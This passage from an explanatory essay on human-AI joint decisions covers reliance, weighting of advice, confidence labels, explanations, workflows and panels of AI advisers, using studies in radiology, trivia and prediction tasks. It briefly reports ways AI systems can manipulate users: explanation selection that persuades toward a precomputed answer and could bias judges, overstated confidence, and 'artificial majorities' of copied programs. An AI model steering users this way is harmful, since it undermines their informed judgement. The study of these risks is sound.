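A rule requiring only that pilots be able to override the automation would not have prevented either crash. In its 2003 chapter, which covers the agency's own systems and not cockpits, the FAA says that an automated system should also keep its users informed of its mode, intent and output, and tell them when it fails. People can use the last word only if they know there is a disagreement and have the time and means to act on it. De Winter and colleagues note that people lose track of an automatic system's mode more easily when it changes mode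 by itself, as MCAS did.

Boeing's repair gave the pilots more control. The new version of MCAS acts once instead of repeatedly, and never pushes the nose down harder than a pilot can counter by pulling back on the column. The original design had, in effect, given one faulty sensor more weight than the other sensor and both pilots combined. The software now compares both sensors and does nothing if their readings disagree, a change that concerns how evidence is weighed more than who has the last word.

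### How much each judgement should count

Psychologists measure the weight that people give to advice in judge-advisor experiments. A participant, the judge, makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then makes a final one. The weight on advice is how far the judge moves, as a share of the distance to the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

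Suppose a valuer prices a house at £300,000, a program prices it at £340,000, and the valuer settles on £312,000. She has moved £12,000 out of a possible £40,000, so her weight on advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the program, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted its figure. People usually move less than halfway towards another person's advice. A group's average weight can be misleading, because it is also 0.3 when three people out of ten adopt the advice outright and seven ignore it.

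Whether 0.3 is too low depends on how accurate the two estimates are. If neither is biased and their errors are unrelated, the best weight on the program is the valuer's squared error divided by the sum of both squared errors. If the valuer's typical error is £30,000 and the program's is £20,000, the best weight is 30² ÷ (30² + 20²), or about 0.69. The combined estimate then has a typical error of about £16,600, compared with about £21,800 at a weight of 0.3.

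A valuer who gives the program too little weight does better than she would alone but worse than the program would alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found this pattern where the AI system was the better party. Low weights may not have caused it in their experiments, most of which asked people to choose between options rather than estimate a number. But the valuer's example shows that a team can do worse than its own adviser even when nobody relies too heavily on bad advice. A plain average of the two estimates would have been more accurate than either, with a typical error of about £18,000.

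When there are only two possible answers, nobody can move part of the way, and weights work like votes of different sizes. If the voters' errors are independent, the best weight for a voter who is right with probability p is

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)),

the natural logarithm of the odds that the voter is right. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose that cancer and no cancer are equally likely to begin with, and that a voter is right with probability p in either case. A vote for cancer is p ÷ (1 − p) times as likely if there is a cancer as if there is none, so it multiplies the odds of cancer by that amount. A vote against cancer divides them by the same amount. Independent votes simply multiply together, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The team can therefore add up the weights on each side and choose the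 heavier side. A voter who is right half the time gets a weight of zero.

Take three radiologists who are each right 75% of the time and a system that is right 85% of the time. Each radiologist has a weight of ln 3, or 1.10, and the system has a weight of 1.73. If the system and one radiologist disagree with the other two, they win by 2.83 to 2.20. If all three radiologists disagree with the system, they win by 3.30 to 1.73. The system's side therefore wins unless all three oppose it. Three ways of deciding then compare as follows:

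- The radiologists' majority is right 0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 84.4% of the time.
- The system alone is right 85% of the time.
- The weighted vote is right 0.85 × (1 − 0.25³) + 0.15 × 0.75³ = 90.0% of the time.

The first part of the last sum covers the cases where the system is right and at least one radiologist agrees with it. The second part covers those where the system is wrong and all three radiologists outvote it.

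The team needs only a rough estimate of the system's accuracy to get this result. Any estimate between 75% and 96.4% gives the system more weight than one radiologist but less than three, so each vote has the same outcome whichever estimate in that range the team uses. If the team's estimate is below 75%, any two radiologists outvote the system and the third, so the system never changes a decision and the team's accuracy is 84.4%. If the estimate is above 96.4%, the system outvotes all three radiologists, so they never change a decision and accuracy is 85%. In this example, the first error (disuse) and the second (misuse) each lower the team's accuracy by about five percentage points.

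But the weight has to suit the kind of case. If the same system were right only 65% of the time on some type of cancer, the rule would be right in 78.8% of those cases, well below what the radiologists would achieve alone.

Adding up votes also means that no one has the last word. In 18% of cases the system and one radiologist outvote the other two, and in about a third of those the two outvoted doctors were right. Those patients would have been better off if the majority of doctors had decided, although that rule does worse overall. A hospital that adopts the weighted vote has to decide beforehand who is responsible for these cases.

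In real screening, unlike in the example, cancer is rare, missing it is worse than a false alarm, and a reader's flag may be stronger or weaker evidence than her all-clear. The method can allow for all of this. The weight of a flag is the logarithm of the ratio between the share of women with cancer whom the reader flags and the share of women without cancer whom she flags. The same formula, applied to the shares she does not flag, gives an all-clear a negative weight. On the counts from the German unit, a flag weighs 2.7 from the average radiologist and 2.5 from Transpara, while an all-clear weighs −1.4 from the radiologist and −2.1 from Transpara. Transpara's flags should therefore count for slightly less than a radiologist's, and its all-clears for a good deal more.

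The unit would add these weights to a starting value of −4.9, the logarithm of the odds that a woman in the programme has cancer. It would recall her if the total passed a threshold, which depends on how many needless recalls the doctors would accept to find one more cancer. The doctors have to choose that number based on their goals, because it cannot be calculated from records of accuracy.

### When the judgements are not independent

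All this arithmetic assumes that the voters make their mistakes independently. Berger and colleagues observe that synergy is well documented when researchers collect independent judgements from people and AI systems and combine them statistically. It is much harder to find once people see the system's output and decide what to do with it.

If the three radiologists in the example simply copy the system, all four votes are the same and accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. Accuracy falls just as far if only one radiologist always copies it, because the weighted rule overrules the system only when all three radiologists disagree with it. If each radiologist instead copies the system in a random half of their cases and judges the rest independently, accuracy is 85.6%.

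Nobody would notice this from the radiologists' individual records, because a radiologist who copies the system is right 85% of the time instead of 75%, so her record improves while the team's accuracy falls. The team also becomes far too confident. When four independent voters who are each right 85% of the time all agree, they are right 99.9% of the time, but four copies of one judgement are right only 85% of the time. If the unit knew which radiologist was copying, it could leave out her vote and follow the majority of the other three voters, which would be right 88.1% of the time.

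Two judges can also make the same errors without copying each other, because some cancers are hard for everyone to see. In the house example, if the correlation between the valuer's errors and the program's reaches two-thirds, the best weight on the valuer's estimate is zero, even though she is no less accurate than before. The two German radiologists seem to have missed many of the same cancers, so adding up their weights overstates how much their agreement should count. When both had found nothing and Transpara gave a score of 10, the weights above imply about a 0.6% chance of cancer, but the unit found it in 1.2% of such cases. The higher rate is roughly what one would expect if the second radiologist's all-clear deserved only half its nominal weight, but it is based on only ten cancers, too few for the exact figure to be reliable.

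A unit that wants to use weights should therefore have its radiologists record their judgements before they see the system's, even though this takes longer. It should also base each radiologist's weight on cases she read without the system, because her accuracy on cases she read with it partly reflects the system's accuracy.

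## Choosing what the system shows and when

Once a hospital has settled who decides, it still has to choose what the radiologist sees on her screen and when. The program could show only a recommendation, add a score for how likely it is to be right, or give reasons, either before or after she looks at the image. These choices affect how readily she accepts good and bad advice, and several that sound helpful have made people's decisions worse in experiments.

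### Stating what the system can do

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, 2019) lists 18 guidelines for designing products that use AI. The first two are to make clear what the system can do and how well it can do it. According to Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, people often misjudge how many mistakes a system makes, even on its intended task. A fitness tracker may miss steps on a hill, or count steps while its owner sits on a swing. An owner who doesn't expect these errors may believe a wrong count, or may notice one, be disappointed and stop using the tracker.

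Following this advice gives users only a little more to read. For mammograms, though, Transpara did better on some types of cancer than on others, so a radiologist would need accuracy figures for each type rather than one overall figure.

Under other guidelines in the set, designers should make it easy to dismiss the system's help and correct its mistakes. Easy dismissal makes false alarms less burdensome, which matters when radiologists reject more than half of the alerts they see, as they did in the nationwide German study. But it also makes correct alerts easy to dismiss. The unit that used Transpara made dismissal harder by requiring a discussion of every score of 10, and it found more cancers as a result. Easy dismissal is better suited to a fitness tracker or a writing aid, where ignoring a good suggestion does little harm, than to cancer screening.

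### Confidence scores

A doctor who knows only a program's overall accuracy can't tell whether it is right about the patient in front of her, so designers add confidence scores, which give the estimated probability that a particular piece of advice is right. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the advice turns out to be right.

Suppose a program suggests diagnoses for 300 patients, 200 of them with a confidence of 70% and 100 with a confidence of 90%. The program is calibrated if 140 of the 200 diagnoses and 90 of the 100 are right. It would then diagnose 230 patients correctly, while a doctor who is right 80% of the time in both groups would diagnose 240 correctly on her own. If she follows the program only where it shows 90%, she gets 160 + 90 = 250 right. But if the program is overconfident, and only 70 of the 100 diagnoses at 90% are right, the same policy gets only 160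 + 70 = 230 right, and she would do better to ignore the program.

Scores also have to vary with the difficulty of the case. A program that showed 77% for all 300 patients would be calibrated too, since about 77% of its diagnoses are right, but the doctor could not use its scores to decide which diagnoses to follow.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested how people respond to accurate and misleading confidence labels. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered a puzzle, saw a suggested answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their minds. The researchers scripted the suggestions so that half were right. In a pilot study, people working alone had got about 26% of answers right. The label matched the suggestion in eight puzzles (high confidence and right, or low confidence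 and wrong), was the wrong way round in seven, and was medium in five.

Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) on puzzles where right suggestions were labelled high-confidence and wrong ones low-confidence, and by 2 points (0 to 4) where the labels were reversed. Labelling a right suggestion low-confidence did the most harm. Participants who had started with a wrong answer usually kept it when the right suggestion was labelled low-confidence, but usually switched when it was labelled high-confidence. Those who had started with the right answer mostly kept it, but they abandoned it more often when the wrong suggestion was labelled high-confidence than when it was labelled low-confidence.

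The experiment shows fairly clearly that people follow the label. It doesn't show how a calibrated system would do against a miscalibrated one, because it compared kinds of puzzle within one system. Every participant also saw the same label on the same puzzle, so some of the difference could come from the puzzles. Calibration reduces the harm caused by following the label but cannot remove it, because even a perfectly calibrated system is wrong in ten of every hundred cases that it marks as 90%, and the user has no warning of which ten.

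Confidence labels are quick to read, and users prefer high ones. On a four-point scale of usefulness, participants rated suggestions labelled with high confidence 0.61 points above those labelled with low confidence. Whether the label fitted the suggestion changed ratings by only 0.12 points. A company that relies on user ratings therefore has a reason to overstate its system's confidence. Overstating confidence may even improve decisions in some settings. Fregosi and colleagues discuss a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which exaggerated confidence made people more accurate. Exaggeration could plausibly help people who put too little weight on good advice, but it would also lead them to accept more bad advice.

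Designers also have to choose whether to express the system's confidence in words or numbers. Fregosi and colleagues used words because people interpret percentages differently. Even researchers have treated 75% as high confidence in one study and medium in another. But nobody can check whether "high" is calibrated until someone specifies the percentage it stands for.

### Explanations

A confidence score helps a doctor decide whether to accept advice, but she learns nothing more about the patient from it. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) borrows a distinction from Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit between a first-order decision, such as which path to take at a fork, and a second-order decision about how to choose, such as whose advice to follow. It argues that research on trust mostly treats the second-order decision as the main problem and neglects the first. An explanation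 could in principle help with both. If a program highlights the patch of tissue its score is based on, a radiologist can examine it and judge for herself.

Showing an explanation only works if people examine what it contains. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely do, because checking every explanation is hard work. People instead form a general impression of the system's competence, and the mere presence of an explanation improves that impression. Explanations also normally support the system's recommendation, so even a wrong recommendation comes with reasons to accept it.

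An explanation that makes people accept all advice more readily has the same effect as giving the system more weight. Suppose a person and a system disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the system is right on 60 of them. If explanations lead the person to accept the system's answer on ten more of these questions, regardless of who is right, she will on average gain six right answers and lose four. If the system is right on only 40, she will on average gain four and lose six.

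*From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations written by a language model. Participants predicted either whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. A conventional statistical model advised them and was right 76% of the time on income and 62% on reoffending. GPT-4 then wrote a short analysis of how each fact about the person, such as education or age, might have led to the advice. It had no access to the model's workings, so these were justifications after the fact. GPT-4 was also less accurate than the model when asked to make the predictions itself, at 59% on income and 56% on reoffending.

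Some participants saw no analyses, some saw them all at once, and some saw them one by one in random order. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance on either task. With 40 to 61 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The researchers suspected that all the analyses at once were too much to take in, and that random order made the useful ones harder to notice.

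They then built a program to choose which analyses to show. It first predicted what the person would have answered alone and combined this with the model's advice to get a target answer, which tended to be more accurate than either. Next it estimated how each analysis would change the person's chance of giving the target answer, using a model trained on the earlier participants. The value of showing an analysis was

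ln(chance of the target answer after it ÷ chance before it).

An analysis that raises the chance from 50% to 60% is worth ln 1.2, or 0.18, and one that lowers it to 40% is worth −0.22. The program added up these expected values over possible sequences of analyses and showed the first analysis in the best sequence. It stopped when the expected gain from continuing was no longer positive.

A second experiment, with 844 participants, compared this adaptive version with the other ways of giving the advice. Over-reliance was lower with the adaptive version than with any of the others on both tasks, but under-reliance did not fall significantly compared with any of them. On the income task, the adaptive group was also more accurate than participants who saw the model's advice without analyses, but the paper reports no significant gain of this kind on the reoffending task. The adaptive group read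 fewer analyses, about three per case on the income task, compared with about five for participants who saw them in random order. The adaptive group still did better when the researchers held the number of analyses equal, so reading fewer does not explain its better results.

The program worked by persuasion, selecting arguments for a target answer it had already computed, although the participant made the final decision. On the income task, the first analysis it showed supported the model's advice in 66% of cases where that advice matched the target answer, and in 5% of cases where it did not. No group simply saw the target answer, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the selected arguments were any better than an honest statement of what the program had computed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of influence is easy to choose, and that somebody could use the same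 method to push judges towards harsher decisions about a particular group.

### Who answers first

People who see advice before they have thought about a case tend to use it as their starting point. Designers have tried to prevent this with cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick judgements so that people have to think. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for the same purpose.

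Buçinca and colleagues tested three kinds of forcing in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants saw a picture of a meal, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a similar-tasting substitute with fewer. A simulated AI advised them and was wrong about the ingredient a quarter of the time. In one forcing design, participants answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the advice. In another they waited 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third they had to click a button to see it. Other participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a warning when the AI's confidence was low. Others worked without AI.

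| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the program was wrong, forcing reduced the share of people who chose the wrong ingredient it suggested from 64% to 48%. People in the forcing designs still did far worse on those questions than people who had no advice. Forcing made no significant difference to overall accuracy. If a quarter of the advice was wrong, the figures imply that people in the forcing designs were right about 67% of the time when the program was right, compared with 72% for those who saw the advice immediately. Forcing had apparently made people more sceptical of good advice as well as bad. On the full task, which included choosing the best substitute, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that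 could be due to chance.

The interface did make the program's mistakes easy to correct, as the guidelines recommend. A participant who rejected the suggested ingredient and picked another got a new list of substitutes to match, so one error did not make the rest of the answer wrong. However, participants could correct only the errors they noticed.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex than immediate advice (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but not significantly. People who enjoy demanding mental work gained the most. On the full task, forcing raised their accuracy from 2% to 11% when the program was wrong, while the gain for others, from 3% to 6%, was not significant. Both groups improved at spotting the ingredient. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that answering first works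 better than waiting or clicking.

Experts who answer before seeing AI advice may stick to their answers. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice shown either from the start or after a provisional diagnosis. Those who diagnosed first revised few of their findings. When they found something the AI had not flagged, they asked for a second opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% for those who saw the advice from the start. Diagnosing first took no longer on average (189 seconds against 191).

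*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) found that answering before seeing an AI's prediction can even increase over-reliance. In the experiment, 298 people imagined working in a university's student support office. They saw the records of 15 students and judged whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI got 11 of the 15 right. About half the participants saw its prediction immediately (a one-step workflow). The rest answered first, then saw the prediction and decided again (a two-step workflow). In each group, about half also saw an explanation that highlighted the three facts most in line with the prediction.

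In the two-step workflow, where people judged a case before seeing the program's prediction, the odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high, with or without explanations. The researchers suggest that people who had already put effort into a case were more open to the program's suggestion. People in this workflow were right 67% of the time before they saw the prediction. Final accuracy for all participants was 73%, the same as the program's.

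The result is weaker than the number of participants suggests, because everyone saw the same four wrong predictions and had nothing to gain or lose by their answers. The difference from the meal experiment may also come from the task. When the simulated program in that experiment overlooked an ingredient, anyone could see the mistake by looking at the plate, whereas nobody can see from a student's grades that she will drop out. Giving a first answer probably protects people from a program's mistakes only when they have good grounds for that answer, and in the student task they had little reason to keep theirs when the program disagreed.

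The two-step workflow took 16.4 minutes on average, against 13.8 for the one-step workflow, or about ten extra seconds per student. In the two-step workflow, people who saw explanations reported more trust than those who did not (3.34 against 3.20 on a five-point scale), but in the one-step workflow they reported less (3.09 against 3.25). A hospital that has tested explanations in one workflow can't assume they will have the same effect in the other.

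Spillner and colleagues conclude that a two-step workflow is best for studying how people and a system differ, but that a one-step workflow may suit everyday use better. They measured whether people decide better after answering once and then seeing advice. Having radiologists record their judgements before they see the system's can still make sense, because a unit that weighs independent judgements can use the first answer and disregard the revision, so it doesn't matter whether the advice would have swayed the radiologist.

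Some designers divide the decision into stages. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) tested this on fact-checking, with a workflow that showed people the AI's intermediate steps and asked for decisions along the way. People reported about as much trust as they did with other workflows. Whether the extra steps helped depended heavily on how well people judged each one, so this design also requires effort from the user.

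### Adapting to the user's trust

Most of these designs treat every user alike, although someone who already doubts the system needs a different prompt from someone who accepts everything. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) had earlier proposed estimating how likely the person and the AI each were to be right on a case, and adapting the display or workflow accordingly. This method depends on an accurate model of the person's decisions. It was only slightly better than using the AI's confidence to find cases where the person or the AI could make up for the other's weakness.

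In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) adapted the display to users' trust in the AI. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and decided again. They then learned the correct answer, feedback that Berger and colleagues found missing from most experiments, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. One group was laypeople answering school science questions, and another was doctors diagnosing patients from a list of symptoms. Most of the experiments used a simulated AI so that the researchers could control its accuracy.

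Trust predicted what people did on the next problem. When the doctors' first diagnosis differed from the AI's, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The assistant therefore showed a supporting explanation when trust was below 5. When trust was above 8, it showed a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons why its own answer might be wrong.

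Supporting explanations reduced under-reliance when trust was low, and counter-explanations reduced over-reliance when trust was high. Each type worked better when the assistant showed it only at those times than when it showed it every time. Doctors who saw supporting explanations for every case made less accurate decisions than doctors who saw none.

The main result is a reduction in inappropriate reliance of "up to 38%". Inappropriate reliance here is the sum of two rates, the share of wrong advice that people switched to and the share of right advice that they refused. Both rates include only problems on which the person first disagreed with the AI. When the assistant gave supporting explanations at moments of low trust, the sum fell by 9% to 38% across three settings. Because the two rates have different bases, their sum can exceed 100%, and it is not the share of decisions that went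 wrong.

The paper's wording leaves unclear whether 38% means percentage points or a proportion of the earlier level, and the two can differ a lot. A further test on the science questions replaced the simulated AI with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B. At moments of low or high trust, the sum fell from 83.5% to 68.2%, a drop of 15 percentage points, or 18% of the starting level. Final accuracy at those moments rose from 58.4% to 67.8%.

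The way the researchers chose cases also weakens these comparisons, because a participant who distrusted the AI throughout contributed many low-trust moments and one who never distrusted it contributed none. When the researchers averaged over people instead of moments, the results varied widely from person to person. With only 20 or 30 people per condition, a few unusual participants could change the size of the effect considerably.

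Srinivasan and Thomason also tried delays on the science questions. When trust was high, making people wait ten seconds after they saw the advice reduced over-reliance. When trust was low, showing a ten-second message that the AI was thinking had little effect. The message was false, since the AI was doing no extra computation. People shown supporting explanations had to wait 15 seconds before answering, so some of the explanations' benefit may have come from the extra time. Adding a delay only when trust is very low or very high takes less time than delaying every case, but even ten seconds may be too long in an emergency department.

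The larger practical difficulty is measuring trust. In the experiments, people had to rate their trust after every problem, and few doctors would do that all day. The researchers tried to infer trust from the record instead, using five methods based on such things as how often the AI had recently been right. The best estimates had a correlation of only about 0.5 with people's ratings. No method scored above 0.5 on a standard measure of how well it detected moments of low or high trust, where 1 is perfect. An assistant that misjudged trust might give supporting arguments to someone who was already accepting too much of its advice.

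Even measuring someone's trust perfectly would not show whether it was misplaced. A doctor who rates her trust in a system at 9 out of 10, when the system is right 99% of the time, does not need a counter-explanation on every case, and the interruptions might lead her to reject good advice. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing trust with the system's accuracy instead of using fixed thresholds. They also want assistants to disclose that they are modelling the user's trust. Users who know this may reasonably wonder whether an explanation appeared because it was relevant to the case or because the assistant had rated them as too sceptical.

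## What changes when several people or several systems decide

In most of the experiments on displays, one person worked with one system. When several people decide together, they usually trust the system to different degrees, and each can see how much the others rely on it. A doctor who doubts a program may accept its advice because two colleagues already have. If the team consults several systems, she may have to disagree with several programs as well as her colleagues.

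### Conformity and hidden profiles

Conformity means adjusting one's judgements or behaviour to match those of others. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) describes two forms of it. In informational conformity, a person follows the others because she thinks they are more likely to be right. In normative conformity, she follows them to be accepted or to avoid the social consequences of differing from them. In Solomon Asch's experiment, people answered an easy visual question after everyone around them had given the same wrong answer. On average, they went along with the others in 37% of trials.

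Informational conformity is often sensible, since several independent judges are usually more accurate than one. It becomes a mistake when the others have no grounds of their own, for example because they all copied their answer from the same program. Normative conformity does harm by hiding the person's continued disagreement from the group.

The group may then miss facts as well as opinions. Psychologists study this with the hidden-profile task, which *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (2022) traces to Stasser and Titus in 1985. Members share some facts, but each also knows something the others don't, and the group can find the right answer only by pooling this private knowledge. Discussions tend to go over the shared facts instead.

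In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), groups of three strangers used text chat to choose one of three candidates for a university post. Each candidate had ten ratings. Everyone saw four of them, and each member privately saw two more. The right choice was the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings, but the ratings each member saw favored a different candidate. Without help, only 15 of 46 groups voted unanimously for the right candidate.

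Adding an AI adviser could make this worse. An adviser that has only the shared facts will tend to recommend whatever those facts favour, and the group may mistake its recommendation for an independent opinion. Suppose one doctor knows that the patient stopped taking a drug last week, but the program's data doesn't include this. If she defers to the program's recommendation, the group loses the one fact that could have corrected it.

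### Delegating and adopting in a trivia tournament

People can rely on a system by letting it act alone before they see its answer, or by accepting its suggestion afterwards. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, measured both in the same teams. They ran a trivia tournament in which 23 experienced players in nine teams played 24 matches with 16 AI agents. Other participants had built the agents on language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the agents' accuracy ranged from about 30% to 80%. Before each round, teams picked two agents as teammates. They knew the agents only by nicknames such as "Magicarp" and had to work out from play which were good.

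Each match began with a moderator reading a question aloud, hardest clues first. Any person or agent could interrupt with an answer. A right answer earned ten points, a wrong one usually lost five, and a team that answered wrongly could not answer that question again. Teams could mute an agent to stop it from interrupting for the rest of the game. Muting was therefore a decision about delegation, and the researchers recorded 387 responses of this kind. One agent heard the start of a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The right answer was Christ, and the agent's team immediately asked to mute it.

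A team that won the first question then got another question, in three parts. For each part, the players agreed on their own answer, saw their two agents' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. This produced 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an agent's answer.

Teams delegated fairly well. Eight of the nine scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their agents on throughout, and together the teams captured 79% of the gain available to someone who knew in advance how every question would go. Their timing was poor, though. By that standard, only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, while 73% came too late. Another 18% came too early, by an average of 9.8 questions in a game of 20. (Gor and colleagues also report that muting came 3.4 questions too early on average. That can't be right if the other figures are, because the early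 decisions would shift the average by less than two questions.)

Teams muted an agent too late more often than too early, but muting too early was the larger error. A team that mutes too early never sees the interruptions that would have changed its mind, while one that mutes too late loses points on a few bad interruptions and can tell from them that something is wrong.

On adoption, the teams did much better than either side alone.

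| Who answered | Share right |
|---|---|
| Players before seeing the agents' answers | 42.8% |
| One of the team's two agents, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better of the two agents on each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Players after seeing the agents' answers | 81.7% |

Vaccaro and colleagues mostly failed to find this synergy when the AI was the stronger party. Differences between the tournament and a typical experiment might explain why it appeared here. The players were experts, had two agents to compare and could learn about them over several rounds. When the two agents disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% of the time by the end. The organisers had also commissioned questions on which people and AI would have different strengths, which favours combining them. Because nothing was assigned at random, the tournament can't show which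 of these differences mattered.

Gor and colleagues count two kinds of error. Teams missed help in 3.9% of cases, keeping a wrong initial answer although an agent had supplied the right one. They were misled in 1.7% of cases, giving up a right answer for an agent's wrong one. Both rates are low, but the first makes teams look better than they were because it leaves out those that abandoned a wrong answer and then chose the wrong agent. When players did not know the answer and had to work out which agent to trust, they chose correctly only 83.3% of the time. The counts behind the two error rates are also somewhat unreliable, since the rates are based on 998 and 666 cases, which add up to more than the 1,440 decisions.

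When one agent repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team kept its wrong answer in 20 of 31 cases (64.5%). Those 20 cases make up about half of all the missed help in the tournament. Confident teams did worst, keeping the wrong answer in 17 of 21 cases.

Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but their own counts suggest that the teams were following a reasonable rule. In at least 183 cases, the team was right, one agent agreed and the other did not. Compared with the 31, this means that when anyone had the right answer, a team that had one agent's agreement was right about six times out of seven. Always switching to the dissenting agent would have been far worse. A team could improve on the rule only by examining the dissenter's reasons, and some did. In one round, one agent agreed with the players with 95% confidence, and the other gave a different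 answer with 80% confidence. The players switched to the second agent's answer because its explanation cited the text of the question, and they were right.

The agents' confidence scores did little to help teams choose between answers. Different builders had set the scores on different scales, and teams that chose an answer by its score were right only about half the time. If people are going to compare systems, 90% from one must mean the same as 90% from another, and calibrating each system separately is not enough to ensure this.

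### Panels of AI advisers

The tournament teams always had two agents, so the results can't show whether more would have been better. Tsuchiya and Baba gave people one, three or five AI advisers. In their main experiment, 260 people recruited online in Japan each judged 50 cases from one of three tasks: predicting income or reoffending, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues, or predicting whether a speed dater would want to meet their partner again. Participants answered first, read each adviser's prediction and explanation in turn, and then answered again. Every adviser was right on 35 of the 50 cases (70%), while people working alone were right about 64% of the time.

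Three advisers were better than one on two of the tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. The number of advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

How people responded to the advice depended heavily on whether the advisers agreed. The table covers cases where a person had three advisers and their first answer differed from the majority's.

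| Task | Switched when the majority was right: advisers unanimous | Same, advisers split 2–1 | Kept a right answer when the majority was wrong: advisers unanimous | Same, advisers split 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

Unanimous advisers made people more willing to accept good advice and much less able to resist bad advice. On questions about income, participants who had been right kept their answer only about a fifth of the time when all three advisers were wrong, and roughly three times as often when one adviser dissented.

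With five advisers, people who disagreed with the majority about reoffending switched to its answer 67% of the time when it was unanimous, 38% when one adviser dissented and 21% when two did. The pattern was the same for dating. On income, a single dissenter made no significant difference. When the advisers split three to two, people were no more accurate after the advice than before it, and they were less confident on income and reoffending. These close splits may be why five advisers did no better than three.

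It is less clear whether this was conformity in Asch's sense, because even a person who felt no pressure would give more weight to three advisers who agreed than to two against one. Tsuchiya and Baba think that both pressure and the weight people gave to agreement played a part. Some participants did describe pressure, and one wrote that "repeated similar opinions felt pressuring." But people who reported more pressure switched significantly more often in only one of the nine combinations of task and panel size, which could easily be chance. The researchers also did not choose which cases the advisers agreed on, and those cases may have been easier. In a second experiment, giving the advisers human names, faces and a conversational tone made no significant difference to accuracy or to how often people followed the advice.

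### Why agreement between similar systems is weak evidence

If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, a unanimous answer to a yes-or-no question is right 92.7% of the time. With five advisers, the figure is 98.6%. Agreement between copies of one program doesn't make an answer more likely to be right, and neither did agreement from the radiologists who copied the system.

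Most real systems fall in between, and there a unanimous answer from a larger panel can be less reliable than one from a smaller panel. Suppose five systems learned from the same flawed data, so they all give the same wrong answer on 20% of cases. On the other 80%, each is right 87.5% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Each system is still right on 70% of all cases.

- When three of these systems agree unanimously, they are right 72.7% of the time.
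- When all five agree unanimously, they are right 67.2% of the time.
- When four agree and one dissents, the four are right 99.7% of the time.

If one of the five systems disagrees, the flaw they share did not decide the answer in that case. Without a shared flaw, five systems seldom all agree, and larger panels do so even less often, so unanimity becomes stronger evidence of the flaw as the panel grows. Real flaws are less uniform in their effects, and a single dissent would rarely be so reassuring. Still, a user who looks only at how many systems agree could place the most trust in the least reliable answers.

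The advisers in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment behaved differently. They were decision trees, simple models that reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests. All of them came from a single random forest, a method that trains each tree on a different random sample of the data so that the trees' mistakes differ. When all five trees agreed, they were highly accurate, so following them was usually wise. People can consult several commercial chatbots together without anyone having made sure that the chatbots' mistakes differ.

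The users of such a panel may not know how alike its members are. Two of the trivia agents answered the three-part questions using the same four language models in different roles. A team that picked both would have seen two nicknames and two explanations, with no way of telling how much the second opinion added. Gor and colleagues report that teams were right every time they switched to an answer that both agents shared. But that calculation excludes questions on which neither the players nor the agents had the right answer, which is where shared mistakes would show up.

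*AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (Cui and Yasseri, 2024) describes the wisdom of crowds as the pooling of independent judgements from a large and diverse group. A team can check how independent its AI systems are by asking what each one learned from and which model it runs on, and by testing how often they make the same mistakes on cases with known answers. If the team uses log-odds weights, a second system that always errs with the first should get no weight. Copies of a program cost almost nothing to make, so Tsuchiya and Baba warn that someone could create an "artificial majority" to steer users, which would be much harder with human advisers.

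### Groups compared with individuals

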